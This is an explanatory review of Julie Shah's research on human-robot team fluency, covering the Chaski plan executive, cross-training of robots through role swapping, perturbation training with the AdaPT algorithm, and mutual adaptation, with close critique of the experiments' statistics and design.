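# Julie Shah's research on human-robot team fluency, shared mental models and cross-training

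## From studies of human teamwork to the Chaski plan executive, up to 2011

Julie Shah is a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people and robots can work side by side on the same physical task. Since her doctoral research there, she has tested whether a robot becomes a better partner when its software copies the habits of good human teams.

When Shah began her research, robot assistants mostly waited for orders. Her doctoral thesis, *Fluid Coordination of Human-Robot Teams* (2011), gives the example of Penelope, a robotic surgical assistant that fetched instruments one command at a time. This was more work for the surgeon than operating with a human assistant who could anticipate the next step. Shah wanted a robot that could provide what was needed without being asked, and she looked for guidance in research on military tactical teams, aircrews and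 medical trauma teams, all of which work under pressure.

### Team fluency and shared mental models

Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, defines team fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team" and treats it as a goal separate from efficiency. A team can finish a task quickly and still feel jerky to its human member.

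Researchers measure fluency with timings and questionnaires. The most important timing in Shah's early work is human idle time, the time a person spends waiting for or watching the robot instead of working. Hoffman also measures the robot's idle time; functional delay, the gap between one partner finishing and the other starting; and the time when both partners are active. Shah's later experiments record something close to this last measure as concurrent motion, the time when both partners are moving. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, added the time when nobody is doing anything and the mismatch between when a partner needs a shared resource and when it becomes free. Questionnaires remain in use. *Learning to Assist* (2026) applied fluency scales to a robot whose movements come from a trained neural network.

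A shared mental model is overlapping knowledge among teammates of who should do what, and when. Psychologists use the idea to explain how good teams coordinate with little talk. A nurse who shares the surgeon's understanding of the operation can have a clamp ready before the surgeon asks for it. In one study Shah reviews, teams that agreed on roles and strategy before a radar-tracking task communicated more efficiently during it and scored higher.

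Shah took three findings from this literature. Good teams divide the work as they go rather than settling it all beforehand, and they shift jobs between members when circumstances change. They also often announce when they start or finish part of the task, and teams that do this more tend to perform better. Finally, members consider how their actions affect the others, using the shared mental model to anticipate what a partner will need and avoid keeping that partner waiting.

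Shah also ran her own experiment, in which 30 pairs of people each built four block structures. One partner could touch only the tan blocks and the other only the colored ones, and there were too few blocks to have all four structures standing at once, so in a badly coordinated pair someone soon had to wait. Half the pairs raced against a displayed clock. Idle time correlated strongly with completion time, at 0.92 for the racing pairs and 0.90 for the others. The correlation is partly an almost automatic result of taking longer, since a slower pair has more time in which one partner can be idle. It does not establish that reducing idle time would make a team faster.

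The same experiment made Shah wary of commands. People responded to 99% of explicit commands with their next action, compared with 80% of hints and status reports. She proposed that a command disrupts the partner's work by making them drop what they are doing, whereas a hint lets them fit the request in at a convenient moment. She did not measure that disruption, so her explanation remains a hypothesis.

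### How Chaski works

Chaski is a plan executive, software that decides which action a robot takes next, and when, as it carries out a plan. In *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011) base its design on findings about human teamwork. A written plan takes the place of the shared mental model. The robot chooses its jobs at the last moment, announces when it starts and finishes each one, and favors choices that keep the person busy.

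The plan lists the activities, their order where order matters, the deadlines, and what each partner can do. Every activity has a start and an end, and each of these is a point in time, X. A constraint on two such points has the form

(Xk − Xi) ∈ [a, b]

which means that at least a and at most b seconds must pass between them. For an activity that either partner could do, the bounds depend on who does it. In the task that Shah's team later used, fetching a bag of parts has a = 15 and b = 30 if the person goes, and a = 65 and b = 120 if the robot goes. A further rule stops either partner from doing two things at once.

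The difficulty is adjusting the plan quickly enough. Even a short plan allows thousands of ways to assign and order the tasks, and the person may disrupt any of them by being slow or picking an unexpected job. Earlier systems usually fixed the division of labor beforehand and adjusted only the timing during the work. When the division had to change, they had to replan, which could take tens of seconds, longer than a partner in an operating room will wait.

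Chaski does the heavy computing before the work starts. In a small example plan from Shah's thesis, two robot arms share a table and have 110 seconds to finish. Either arm may clear a ball from the middle, which takes the left arm 32 to 39 seconds and the right arm 42 to 55. The left arm must also pick up a striped ball and hold it out. The right arm must reach for that ball, which takes at least 18 seconds, and put it away, which takes at least 42.

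Chaski first builds a relaxed plan, in which clearing the ball takes 32 to 55 seconds and no particular agent is assigned to it. It then calculates the extra time limits that each specific choice of agent and order adds. For example, if the right arm clears the ball first, its three jobs need at least 42 + 18 + 42 = 102 seconds, so it has to begin within 8 seconds of the start and finish clearing within 50. Chaski stores only these extra limits, as differences from the relaxed plan, and discards any assignment that cannot meet the deadline. This cuts the number of stored constraints from 38 to 26 in this toy case, and by up to about a factor of ten in larger plans.

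During the work, every start or finish triggers an update:

1. Chaski strikes out the assignments and orderings that the latest event has made impossible.
2. From what remains, it lists the activities whose prerequisites are complete and computes the window of time in which each could begin.
3. It ranks them by how little waiting they would force on the person.
4. If the present moment falls inside the window of the best-ranked activity open to the robot, the robot announces that it is taking the job and starts.

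Chaski bases the ranking on the sum of the shortest possible gaps in the person's work, including the waits before the first job and after the last. It computes this sum in advance for every assignment and ordering of jobs. In Shah's example of a bottleneck, a robot has two jobs, and either partner can do a third, which cannot begin until a particular one of the robot's two jobs is complete. Each job takes 5 to 10 minutes. If the robot does all three, the person is idle for at least 15 minutes. If the robot leaves the third job to the person, the minimum idle time is 10 minutes when the robot does the unrelated job first and 5 minutes when it does the blocking job first, so Chaski ranks the latter order highest.

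This number is a lower bound on human idle time. Chaski calculates it from the most favorable durations, so a choice with a bound of zero can still leave a person waiting.

Shah proves that any sequence Chaski completes will satisfy the plan's constraints, and that Chaski will not leave the team unable to finish the plan. Both proofs assume that everyone follows the plan, including the time bounds it sets for the person.

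To test speed, she generated 150 random two-partner plans of 13, 15 or 17 activities. Of these, 54 were "moderately sized", with thousands of feasible combinations each. Chaski updated 89% of the 54 within 250 milliseconds, her benchmark for human reaction time. An earlier method by Ioannis Tsamardinos and Martha Pollack, which keeps every combination as a separate schedule, did so for 24%. This was a real advance, but computing time still grew exponentially with the number of activities, and 17 activities is a short job for a factory or a spacewalk.

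Chaski can also run in a mode that Shah calls Leader and Assistant, in which the robot must keep certain jobs open until the human leader has passed them up. The robot sometimes stands still because the person might yet want the job, and Shah expected teams in this mode to wait more and finish later than teams of equals. Her experiment with people tested only the equal mode.

### The experiment with Nexi

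The test robot was Nexi, a wheeled machine about four feet tall with two arms and an expressive face. Sixteen people each worked with it twice, building three block structures each time as fast as they could. The person did all the building. The parts for the upper levels lay in six bags on the floor. Because the person could fetch at most one bag between structures, the robot had to fetch at least three.

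Eight people worked with Nexi under Chaski. The other eight used set phrases, such as "Nexi, bring me the Blue Squares," to tell it what to fetch. In both groups, the person and the robot announced when they started and finished each activity.

Durations from Shah and colleagues illustrate where Chaski's advantage could come from, although this is a calculation and not a result of the experiment. The person takes 45 to 80 seconds to build the base of the first structure, the robot takes 65 to 120 seconds to fetch the bag for the next level, and the person has nothing else to do in the meantime.

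| When the robot sets off | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the person | 0 s (the base takes at least as long as the fetch) | 120 − 45 = 75 s |
| Only when the base is done | 65 s | 120 s |

An early departure saves the person between 45 and 80 seconds, whoever decides on it. A person who thinks to give the order before picking up the first block saves the same amount of time.

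The measured results, from the fuller account in Shah's thesis, were these (means, with standard deviations in brackets):

| | Chaski | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time, first trial | 5 s (10) | 45 s (34) |
| Human idle time, second trial | 8 s (11) | 43 s (33) |
| Completion time, first trial | 816 s (116) | 924 s (221) |
| Completion time, second trial | 674 s (157) | 726 s (174) |

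Average idle time fell 85%, from about 44 seconds to 6, and the difference was statistically significant in both trials. Completion time was 12% lower in the first trial and 7% lower in the second, but neither difference was significant.

In the command group, teams waited an average of 44 seconds, about 5% of a trial of nearly fourteen minutes. An 85% reduction in waiting could therefore save a team only about 38 seconds. Completion times within a group varied by two or three minutes from one team to the next, so an experiment with eight teams per group had little chance of detecting an effect that small. The experiment leaves open whether Chaski makes teams faster, and it suggests that waiting was never a large part of the time on this task.

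Most of the people giving the orders must have ordered parts ahead or found other building to do while the robot fetched them. Had they sent the robot only when they ran out of parts, and then sat and watched, they would have waited more than three minutes over three fetches, rather than 44 seconds. One wrote that fluency "largely depended on my foresight and ability to multi-task", which fairly describes the work that Chaski took over.

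The questionnaire gave a weaker result. Answers differed significantly on only one of 17 statements, "Nexi was trustworthy", which averaged 4.88 out of 5 with Chaski and 3.88 with commands. With 17 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such difference, so this is weak evidence that Chaski increased trust. "The team worked fluently together" averaged 4.38 and 4.13, which is not a meaningful difference in a sample this small. People who had waited longer for the robot even tended to give it more of the credit.

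This is awkward for a research program about fluency, because the timed measure improved sharply but participants hardly seemed to notice. Later work suggests that the mismatch was not unique to Nexi. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, showed online viewers videos of a person and a robot arm in which the person was idle for 73% to 86% of the task. For seven of eight statements about fluency, the evidence was against any effect of this variation. Ratings of the team's fluency did rise clearly when the two partners spent more time active together and less time idle together. Human idle time therefore looks like a poor substitute for asking people about fluency, although these viewers were only watching, and someone kept waiting may well feel it more than a spectator does.

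### What the comparison leaves open

Shah and colleagues present the drop in idle time as the first evidence that human-robot teamwork improves when a robot copies the strategies of human teams. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the control robot followed step-by-step commands and the two groups therefore differed in several ways. The Chaski robot chose its own jobs, made those choices late, and made them to keep the person busy, and the person did not have to give orders. Any of these differences could explain the result. Frequent progress reports could not, since both groups made them.

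A better test of the human-team idea would have compared Chaski with another self-directed planner, such as one that followed a fixed schedule or one that chose late but ignored the person's waiting. If the fixed schedule had done as well, the benefit would have come from automation rather than from anything specific to human teamwork. The main measure is also somewhat circular, because Chaski was found to reduce human idle time and it ranks its options by an estimate of that same quantity.

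Chaski also needed people to write the plan in advance, including every activity and time bound. Shah's team took the bounds for the Nexi task from a pilot study. Chernova and Breazeal (2010), in *Learning Temporal Plans from Observation of Human Collaborative Behavior*, note that all such systems up to then had needed this kind of preparation, and they proposed learning plans from recordings of people playing an online game together. The model in Chaski was therefore "shared" only in the sense that a programmer gave the robot a description of the job that the participant also received.

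Chaski relied on unambiguous announcements rather than inferring what anyone intended. Participants read these announcements from a script, and the experimenters could bypass the speech recognizer when it failed. One person in the Chaski group nonetheless wrote that Nexi "understood everything that I said". The robot had met this person's expectations so well that they credited it with an understanding it did not have. Although pleasant when the plan is right, this impression could badly mislead people on a task where the plan is wrong.

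Chaski could not replan if someone abandoned an activity halfway, so the rules of the experiment required both partners to finish whatever they had announced. This restriction fits poorly with the first finding from the human studies, that good teams rearrange the work as circumstances change. Chaski could rearrange only jobs that nobody had started, and only among the possibilities already in its plan. Shah acknowledges a related weakness in the model, which assumes that the person, like the robot, will always act to meet the plan's deadlines. She proposed experiments to test whether people do.

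Chaski also adjusted to a person's choices during a trial but carried nothing it had learned about that person into the next one. Shah suspected that this was one reason for the flat questionnaire scores. In an earlier experiment by Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal, a robotic lamp had learned its partner's habits over ten rounds, and people had rated the teamwork more highly. Research on human teams had found that crews performed better when their members had trained in one another's jobs. This offered a way for partners to learn about each other, and Shah's group next tried having people swap roles with a robot.

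## Cross-training: people and robots swap roles, 2012 to 2015

Cross-training teaches team members one another's jobs. In the lightest version, which psychologists call positional clarification, trainees are briefed on what their teammates do. In positional modeling, a trainee watches a teammate work, and in positional rotation, the trainee does the teammate's job for a while. A navigator who has spent a session at the controls has a better idea of what the pilot needs to hear and when. Shah and her graduate student Stefanos Nikolaidis built a version of positional rotation for a person and a robot.

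### What cross-training does for human teams

They relied mainly on *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002), which reports two experiments with 45 and 49 teams working in computer simulations. In both, cross-training gave teammates more similar mental models of how they should work together. Teams with more similar models tended to coordinate better and, through that, to perform better. The results were less consistent on how deep the training had to go, which matters because rotating teammates through each other's roles takes longer than briefing them.

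Other studies found more limited benefits. In *The impact of cross training and workload on team functioning*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) found that rotation worked for highly interdependent jobs on a simulated radar task, but that cross-training mattered only under high workload. *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* tested three-person teams on simulated helicopter missions and found only weak support for full cross-training.

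Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, credit Marks and colleagues with finding that teams with similar mental models outperform teams whose models are more accurate but less alike. This is their reason for fitting the robot to each new partner. A robot that learned an excellent way of doing a job from expert teams could still clash with a worker who does the steps in a different order.

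The evidence from human teams is more mixed than that. *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000), a dissertation that appears to cover the first of the two Marks experiments, found that the accuracy of a team's mental models predicted how well it coordinated, but their similarity did not. In *Team mental models and team performance*, Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore army. They measured similarity by comparing the soldiers' mental models with one another, and accuracy by comparing them with those of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six military tasks, and both similarity and accuracy predicted the scores. Lim and Klein also review earlier studies of accuracy, which contradict one another. In one of them, the best teams were those that shared high-quality models of teamwork. Soldiers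 who agree on the wrong priority can still coordinate well in pursuing it. Similarity probably does help a team, but these studies give little reason to treat it as a substitute for accuracy.

### A shared mental model as a Markov decision process

Chaski's plan was the same for every partner. To make a model that could change with the partner, Nikolaidis and Shah used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to describe decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has four parts:

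- S, the possible states of the task, such as "screw A placed, nothing drilled".
- A, the actions open to the robot, such as drilling screw A or waiting.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the task moves from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a.
- R(s, a), the reward function, which gives the value of taking action a in state s.

The randomness in this MDP comes from the person, whereas in many others it comes from the physical world, such as a wheel slipping. If the robot drills screw A, the next state depends on which screw the person places meanwhile, so the transition function T represents the robot's prediction of what the person will do.

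The robot's own role is its policy, written π, which assigns an action to every state. The researchers computed the best policy by value iteration, which repeats the following calculation for every state until the values V settle:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + 0.9 × Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

A state's value is the immediate reward for the best action plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a tenth at each step. The robot's policy is to take the action that maximizes this sum, so its choice depends on both the rewards it has learned and its prediction of what its partner will do.

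### The two phases of training

Each round of human-robot cross-training has a forward phase, in which the partners keep their normal roles, and a rotation phase, in which they swap.

1. The designer sets starting values for R and T, and the software computes a first policy.
2. In the forward phase, the robot follows that policy while the person does the human job. The software records each state, robot action and next state.
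3. The software updates T from this record.
4. In the rotation phase, the person does the robot's job. The robot does the person's job, choosing its actions at random according to the probabilities in T.
5. The software adds a constant r to R(s, a) for every action a that the person took in a state s.
6. It computes a new policy, and the next round begins.

The robot updates T by counting the person's actions in each state. The designer sets the starting guess with imaginary past observations, using more of them to express more confidence in it. Suppose that in a certain state the person may place either screw B or screw C, and the designer gives each option one prior count. The probability of B starts at 1/2. If the person then places B three times in a row, it rises to (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.8.

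Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty. For two options with probabilities p and q, it is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q, which is 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 0.2. The robot learns more slowly when the designer is more confident in the starting probabilities and so sets higher starting counts. If the designer had started with ten counts for each option, the same three observations would have moved the probability only to 13/23, or 0.57, and lowered the entropy only to 0.99 bits.

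The update to R is cruder. It adds r to the reward for whatever the person does. Suppose that once a screw is in place, the reward is 1 for waiting and 0 for drilling. If later rewards are ignored, the robot waits. The person, now in the robot's role, drills at once. With r = 2, the reward for drilling rises to 2, and after this single demonstration the robot drills too. The researchers note that r has to be large enough, relative to the starting rewards, to change the policy, and they offer the rule as one of several possible ones. The rule reinforces bad habits as much as good ones, a danger that Shah's group took up later.

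The person may also learn something in the rotation phase. The robot roughly imitates the person, using what the software recorded in the forward phase, and the person sees this while playing the robot's role. Nikolaidis and Shah regard this chance for the person to adapt as a key feature of the method.

### The place-and-drill experiment

In a first study, *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2012) tested cross-training only in a virtual environment. They reported that it made the robot's model converge more than training by rewards did, and that people thought the robot better matched their preferences. The study could not show whether either benefit would carry over to work beside a real robot.

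The 2013 experiment added that step. Its 36 participants, recruited at MIT, placed screws in three positions, and an industrial robot arm called Abbie drilled them. Even in this simple task, some people liked to place all the screws before any drilling, while others wanted each one drilled before they placed the next. The researchers asked for each person's preference beforehand and started the robot with a clearly different policy, so that it always had something to learn.

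Participants trained in a simulator, and one group cross-trained. In the other group, the person always placed the screws and the robot always drilled. The person rated each robot action good, neutral or bad, which gave the robot a reward of +r, 0 or −r. This robot used reinforcement learning, adjusting its behavior by trial and error to collect more reward. The researchers used a standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ), and tuned its settings for the task.

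After three rounds, participants went through the states of the task and marked which screw they would place and what they wanted the robot to drill. They then put on a glove that a motion-capture system tracked and did the task with the real Abbie robot. An analyst who didn't know the study's purpose or which group each participant was in measured concurrent motion and human idle time from video.

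Every difference in this table is statistically significant. Questionnaire answers are out of 5, and standard deviations for the timings are in brackets.

| | Cross-training | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Model similarity | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| "Abbie is trustworthy" | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| The real robot acted exactly as the person preferred | 4.74 | 3.12 |
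| Concurrent motion | 5.44 s (1.13) | 3.18 s (2.15) |
| Human idle time | 7.19 s (1.71) | 10.17 s (3.32) |
| Robot idle time | 4.61 s (1.97) | 9.22 s (5.07) |

Model similarity is the share of the robot's drilling actions on which its policy matched what the person had marked. The trust result is better supported than Chaski's, which rested on one statement out of 17, because ratings of several related statements shifted in the same direction by about a point or more.

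The timings cover only the 20 people who shared one strategy, placing the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one. Someone who wanted all the screws in place before any drilling would have had little concurrent motion however well the robot had learned. Among these 20, concurrent motion was 71% higher after cross-training. The cross-trained group was idle for an average of 7.19 seconds, 29% less than the ratings group's 10.17. The paper reported the reduction as 41%, and MIT News repeated that figure, but 41% is how much longer the ratings group was idle than the cross-trained group.

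Nikolaidis and Shah did not compare completion times because, they said, these depend heavily on the strategy a person prefers. That is a fair reason not to compare all 36 people, but it is less convincing for the 20 who had the same strategy. Comparing their times would have shown whether smoother teamwork was also faster.

### Did swapping roles build a shared model?

The experiment gives good evidence that cross-training a robot worked better than the alternative. It is much less clear whether cross-training worked by giving the partners a shared mental model, because the two groups of robots received very different information.

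In the rotation phase, a person could show the robot in one demonstration both what to do and which screw to drill. A rating only scores the robot's last action, and in this experiment Sarsa(λ) moved its estimate of an action's value only 30% of the way toward each new rating. In the earlier example, waiting starts with a value of 1 and drilling with 0. If later rewards are ignored, one rating of −2 lowers the value of waiting to 0.1, so the robot waits again. A second −2 lowers it to −0.53, and the robot then tries drilling. If there are several screws on the bench, the ratings still don't identify which one to drill.

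Nikolaidis and Shah acknowledge that the rotation phase resembles learning from demonstration, an established technique in which a robot copies an expert. MIT News similarly described the algorithm as reinforcement learning modified so that robots could also learn by watching. The obvious explanation of the results is that robots learn a preference faster when someone shows it to them. The cross-training sessions also ran slightly longer, though the researchers could not time them reliably because participants kept stopping to talk to the experimenters.

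The similarity score cannot rule this explanation out. It counts only the robot's actions, so it can rise to 1 because the robot has learned the person's preference, even if the person has learned nothing about the robot. The score can also be low when the person can predict every move the robot makes. Someone in the ratings group might have known that Abbie would wait until all the screws were in, and still have marked a preference for immediate drilling. Participants also marked their own placing actions, and comparing those with T would have tested the robot's knowledge of the human role, but the score omits them.

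The other measure of a shared model was the entropy rate, which averages the robot's uncertainty about the person over the states of the task:

H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′)

Here μ(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, and π is the policy the person wanted, not the one the robot had learned. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, entropy fell significantly further with cross-training. This restriction is awkward for a claim about mutual learning, because it would have excluded anyone who adapted to the robot by changing their preference.

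A follow-up on the same trials found a more serious problem. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, explain that the entropy calculation uses only the states on the person's preferred path. If the person wants each screw drilled immediately and the robot has not learned to do so, the team never reaches most of those states, and their entropy does not change. One participant in the ratings group placed the screws in the same order in every round, yet entropy fell less steeply than in a successful cross-training case, because the robot drilled one screw on time and then waited for all the rest. The person was entirely predictable, so the smaller drop reflected the robot's failure to learn.

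Shah credited the better teamwork to "adaptation on the person's side". She told MIT News that training by reward is "a very one-way passage of information", whereas someone who switches roles can learn what the robot is likely to do. Some of the results fit this explanation. Participants in the ratings group sometimes waited because they were unsure what Abbie would do next, and some stood back while the arm moved, which led to a significant difference between the groups in how close people's hands came to the robot. But in other cases people waited because the robot had not learned their preference. The paper does not report how much of the idle time had each cause, which would be the most direct test of Shah's explanation.

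People may also have hesitated because the robot had behaved badly in training, rather than because they lacked insight that role swapping would have provided. The two groups did not differ significantly in their responses to the statement that they and Abbie were working toward mutually agreed goals.

The experimenters could have separated these explanations by adding a third group, whose members gave the robot the same drilling demonstrations but never watched it take their part. If this group had then worked with Abbie as smoothly as the cross-trained group, the demonstrations would have been enough to explain the result. The experimenters could also have asked everyone to predict the robot's next action, which would have directly tested the human half of a shared model. Without such evidence, Shah's explanation is plausible but untested. The practical result holds under either explanation,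 since swapping roles is a natural way for someone who has never programmed a robot to give it a demonstration.

### Entropy as a sign of human error

The follow-up paper explored another use for the entropy measure. Entropy falls as a person settles into a routine, so it should rise when the person breaks that routine. In the counting example, three placements of screw B brought the entropy down to 0.72 bits. If the person then places screw C, the probabilities become 4/6 and 2/6, and entropy rises back to 0.92 bits.

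Nikolaidis and colleagues examined six trials in which people changed strategy or the teamwork was otherwise inconsistent. One woman had trained the robot to expect the order C-B-A, but with the real robot she placed the screws A-B-C without realizing it, and entropy rose sharply. It also rose when a participant deliberately switched order in the last training round to see how the system would respond. When another participant switched in the second round, entropy hardly changed, partly because it was still high and partly because the robot had not learned to drill on time. Six cases were too few for a statistical test. The researchers suggested that a robot might slow down or stay farther from the person when entropy jumps.

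*Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the work, proposes using the measure to assess human errors as they happen. It also renames what the 2013 paper called "human-robot mental model convergence" to "robot mental model convergence", which better describes a quantity calculated entirely from the robot's side.

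Entropy compares people with their own earlier behavior, so it would change in much the same way after a slip, an experiment or the discovery of a better order. "Error" is therefore too specific a word for what it detects. Slowing down is sensible in all three cases, but correcting the person would make sense only after a slip.

In a master's thesis supervised by Shah, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, Nikolaidis (2014) found that the policies robots learned in training were not robust when people later behaved differently. Nikolaidis proposed treating a person's preference as a hidden quantity that the robot has to infer from the person's actions.

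## Tests on new tasks, mistaken preferences and shared authority, 2014 to 2020

The place-and-drill task had only 27 states. Four years after the experiment, Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) wrote in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* that cross-training does not extend well to tasks with many more states or more complex coordination. Drawing on research on human teams, they added that when a team is large or its members do very different jobs, learning everyone else's role becomes impractical, and people may get worse at their own.

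### Practicing variations of a task

In perturbation training, team members keep their own roles instead of swapping them as in cross-training. They practice varied versions of the task so that they learn to coordinate under conditions they have not met before. In procedural training, the more common method, a team repeats one version until it becomes routine, which works well as long as conditions stay the same.

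A robot in such a team has to turn its experience of the old versions into a good strategy for a new one, and do it quickly enough that its partner is not left waiting. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called Adaptive Perturbation Training (AdaPT). It stores what the robot has learned as Q-values. Q(s, h, r) is an estimate of the total reward still to come if, in state s, the person takes action h and the robot takes action r. The robot learns these estimates in simulation, where it chooses actions for both partners. After each step it moves the relevant estimate slightly toward the latest result:

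new Q = 0.95 × old Q + 0.05 × (reward + best Q in the next state)

If the old estimate is −100 and the latest result suggests −60, the new estimate is −98. At this pace, learning a task from nothing takes hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. AdaPT therefore keeps a full set of Q-values from each training version and adapts all the sets together when a new version arrives:

1. It gives every set a weight of 0.
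2. It picks one set at random, favoring those with higher weights, and uses it to choose actions in a simulated run of the new task.
3. It corrects every set with the results of that run, including the sets it did not pick.
4. It changes the weight of the chosen set to the average reward that set has earned so far.
5. It repeats this many times, favoring high weights more and more strongly, and then works with the person using the set with the highest weight.

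AdaPT picks a set with weight W with probability proportional to e^(τW), where τ starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with each run. If two sets have weights of −150 and −160, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to be picked after 10 runs and 148 times as likely after 50. An earlier algorithm, Policy Reuse in Q-learning, started each new task with a fresh set of values and used the old strategies only to guide what it tried. In the researchers' simulations, AdaPT earned more reward than this algorithm on most versions of a firefighting task.

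### When the robot refuses a suggestion

The partners also negotiate before each step, taking turns to go first. Whoever goes first either announces its own next action or proposes actions for both. When the person makes a proposal, the robot accepts the action the person chose for themselves. It then compares the Q-value of the action proposed for the robot with that of the best action it could take instead, and refuses the proposal if the difference exceeds a set threshold. For example, if the robot's own choice is worth −50 and the person's suggestion −58, the difference is 8, so the robot refuses if the threshold is 5 and accepts if it is 10.

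Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a high threshold suits a robot meant to follow a person's preference rather than earn the most reward. Cross-training had no such setting, because the robot learned to value whatever the person did. The threshold lets the designer choose explicitly between pleasing the partner and doing the task well. It protects the team only if the robot's Q-values are roughly right, since the robot uses them to measure the gap.

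The researchers tried different thresholds with simulated partners. When the partner acted at random, giving the robot more control worked as well or better on eight of ten tasks. When the partner chose sensibly, the robot-led team did better on four tasks and the human-led team on six. The choice of threshold made little difference overall, so in this domain a designer could make the robot more deferential with little loss in performance.

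### The firefighting experiment

The researchers tested the whole system with people on a simulated row of five burning houses. Each fire has an intensity from 0 to 4, where 4 means the house is lost. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 states, over a hundred times as many as the place-and-drill task. The team loses points for every step, for the size of the fires, and for each house that burns down.

Coordination matters because two partners fighting the same fire reduce it by an average of 2.9 levels, while two partners at separate fires remove 1.1 levels each, or 2.2 in total. Fighting the same fire together is better when it is large but wasteful when it is small. Wind spreads fires to neighboring houses, and dryness makes large fires more likely to destroy the house, so the best strategy depends on the weather.

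The experiment had 36 participants in three groups, who all worked with a simulated robot. Two groups practiced the task twice in each of three conditions, first calm, then windy, then dry. In one of these groups the robot used AdaPT, and in the other it used ordinary Q-learning, which kept overwriting a single set of values. The third group practiced the calm version six times with a Q-learning robot. All participants then did three test tasks, and the robot had about a quarter of a second to adjust to each. The table compares the rewards earned by the AdaPT teams with those of the other two groups.

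| Test task | Against varied practice with Q-learning | Against repeated practice with Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, with new starting fires | AdaPT higher (p = 0.0037) | No significant difference |
| Light wind, very dry | No significant difference | AdaPT higher (p = 0.0045) |
| Strong wind, slightly dry | AdaPT higher (p = 0.0491) | AdaPT higher on average, not significant |

AdaPT's advantage over the other robot that had varied practice disappeared on the very dry task, probably because that robot had just finished training in dry conditions and the values it had learned still suited them. AdaPT did clearly better on the calm task, where the other robot had overwritten what it first learned. This is good evidence that the robot's memory matters and that a person's varied experience can't make up for a robot overwriting what it learned. Of the three significant results, the one for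 strong wind is the weakest, and it would not remain significant after correcting for six comparisons.

The evidence for perturbation training itself is weaker. AdaPT teams beat the teams with repeated practice on one of the two unfamiliar tasks, but the two groups differed in both their training and their robot's algorithm. The researchers do not report a comparison between the two Q-learning groups, which would have isolated the effect of varied practice. In questionnaires, participants in the AdaPT group agreed more strongly than those in the repeated-practice group that the team adapted well to different scenarios and that the robot made useful suggestions.

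The experiment did not include cross-training as a condition, so it can't show that perturbation training is better. Every team had one person and one robot, so the experiment didn't test the large teams that motivated the change of method. The researchers also changed the main measure to reward and did not measure human idle time or concurrent motion, so the results show how well the teams did the task but not how smoothly they worked.

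Another 12 people trained with AdaPT in the same simulation and then fought the fires beside a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. Lights under cups represented the fires, and each partner pressed buttons to put them out. On average, these teams did slightly better on all three test tasks than those who stayed in the simulation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The simulation had never shown a robot moving, so it is encouraging that performance held up, although each partner did little more in the physical task than choose a button.

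### When the person prefers the worse plan

AdaPT handles new tasks but has no model of how its partner might differ from other people. Nikolaidis had proposed inferring a partner's hidden preference, and he and Shah's group had already tested the idea in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). In that study, a robot arm held a box while a person refinished its surface. An algorithm sorted demonstrations from 15 earlier participants into four types and worked out a reward function for each, and the robot then inferred which type a new partner belonged to. The 30 participants in the analysis felt that this robot anticipated their actions more than a robot they directed by voice did. Overall task time and human idle time did not differ significantly, though work with the inferring robot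 was faster in two of the four working positions and slower in one where directing the robot was easy.

A robot that identifies its partner's type will still help that partner carry out a bad plan. Nikolaidis made this criticism of his own earlier work after moving to Carnegie Mellon University. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) fault cross-training for fitting the robot to a person's preference without considering whether that preference is a good one. They give the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensors can detect the exit if it faces the door, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way.

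The researchers proposed mutual adaptation, in which the robot leads a willing person toward the better plan and gives way to an unwilling one. They expected that a robot that always insisted on the better plan would damage trust. The robot therefore has to estimate how willing its partner is to adapt. In their model, a person who sees the robot following a different plan switches to it with probability α (alpha), which they call adaptability. The robot can't observe α, so it starts by treating five possible values as equally likely and updates those probabilities based on what the person does.

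Suppose that the partners have pulled in different directions and the person now has a chance to switch. Someone with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α. If small random errors are ignored, multiplying each starting belief by this probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives:

| Value of α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
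| After one refusal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |

The robot's average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.17. Insisting on the better plan is worth the delay while the estimate is high, but once it is low enough, the robot does better to accept the worse plan and get the table out of the room.

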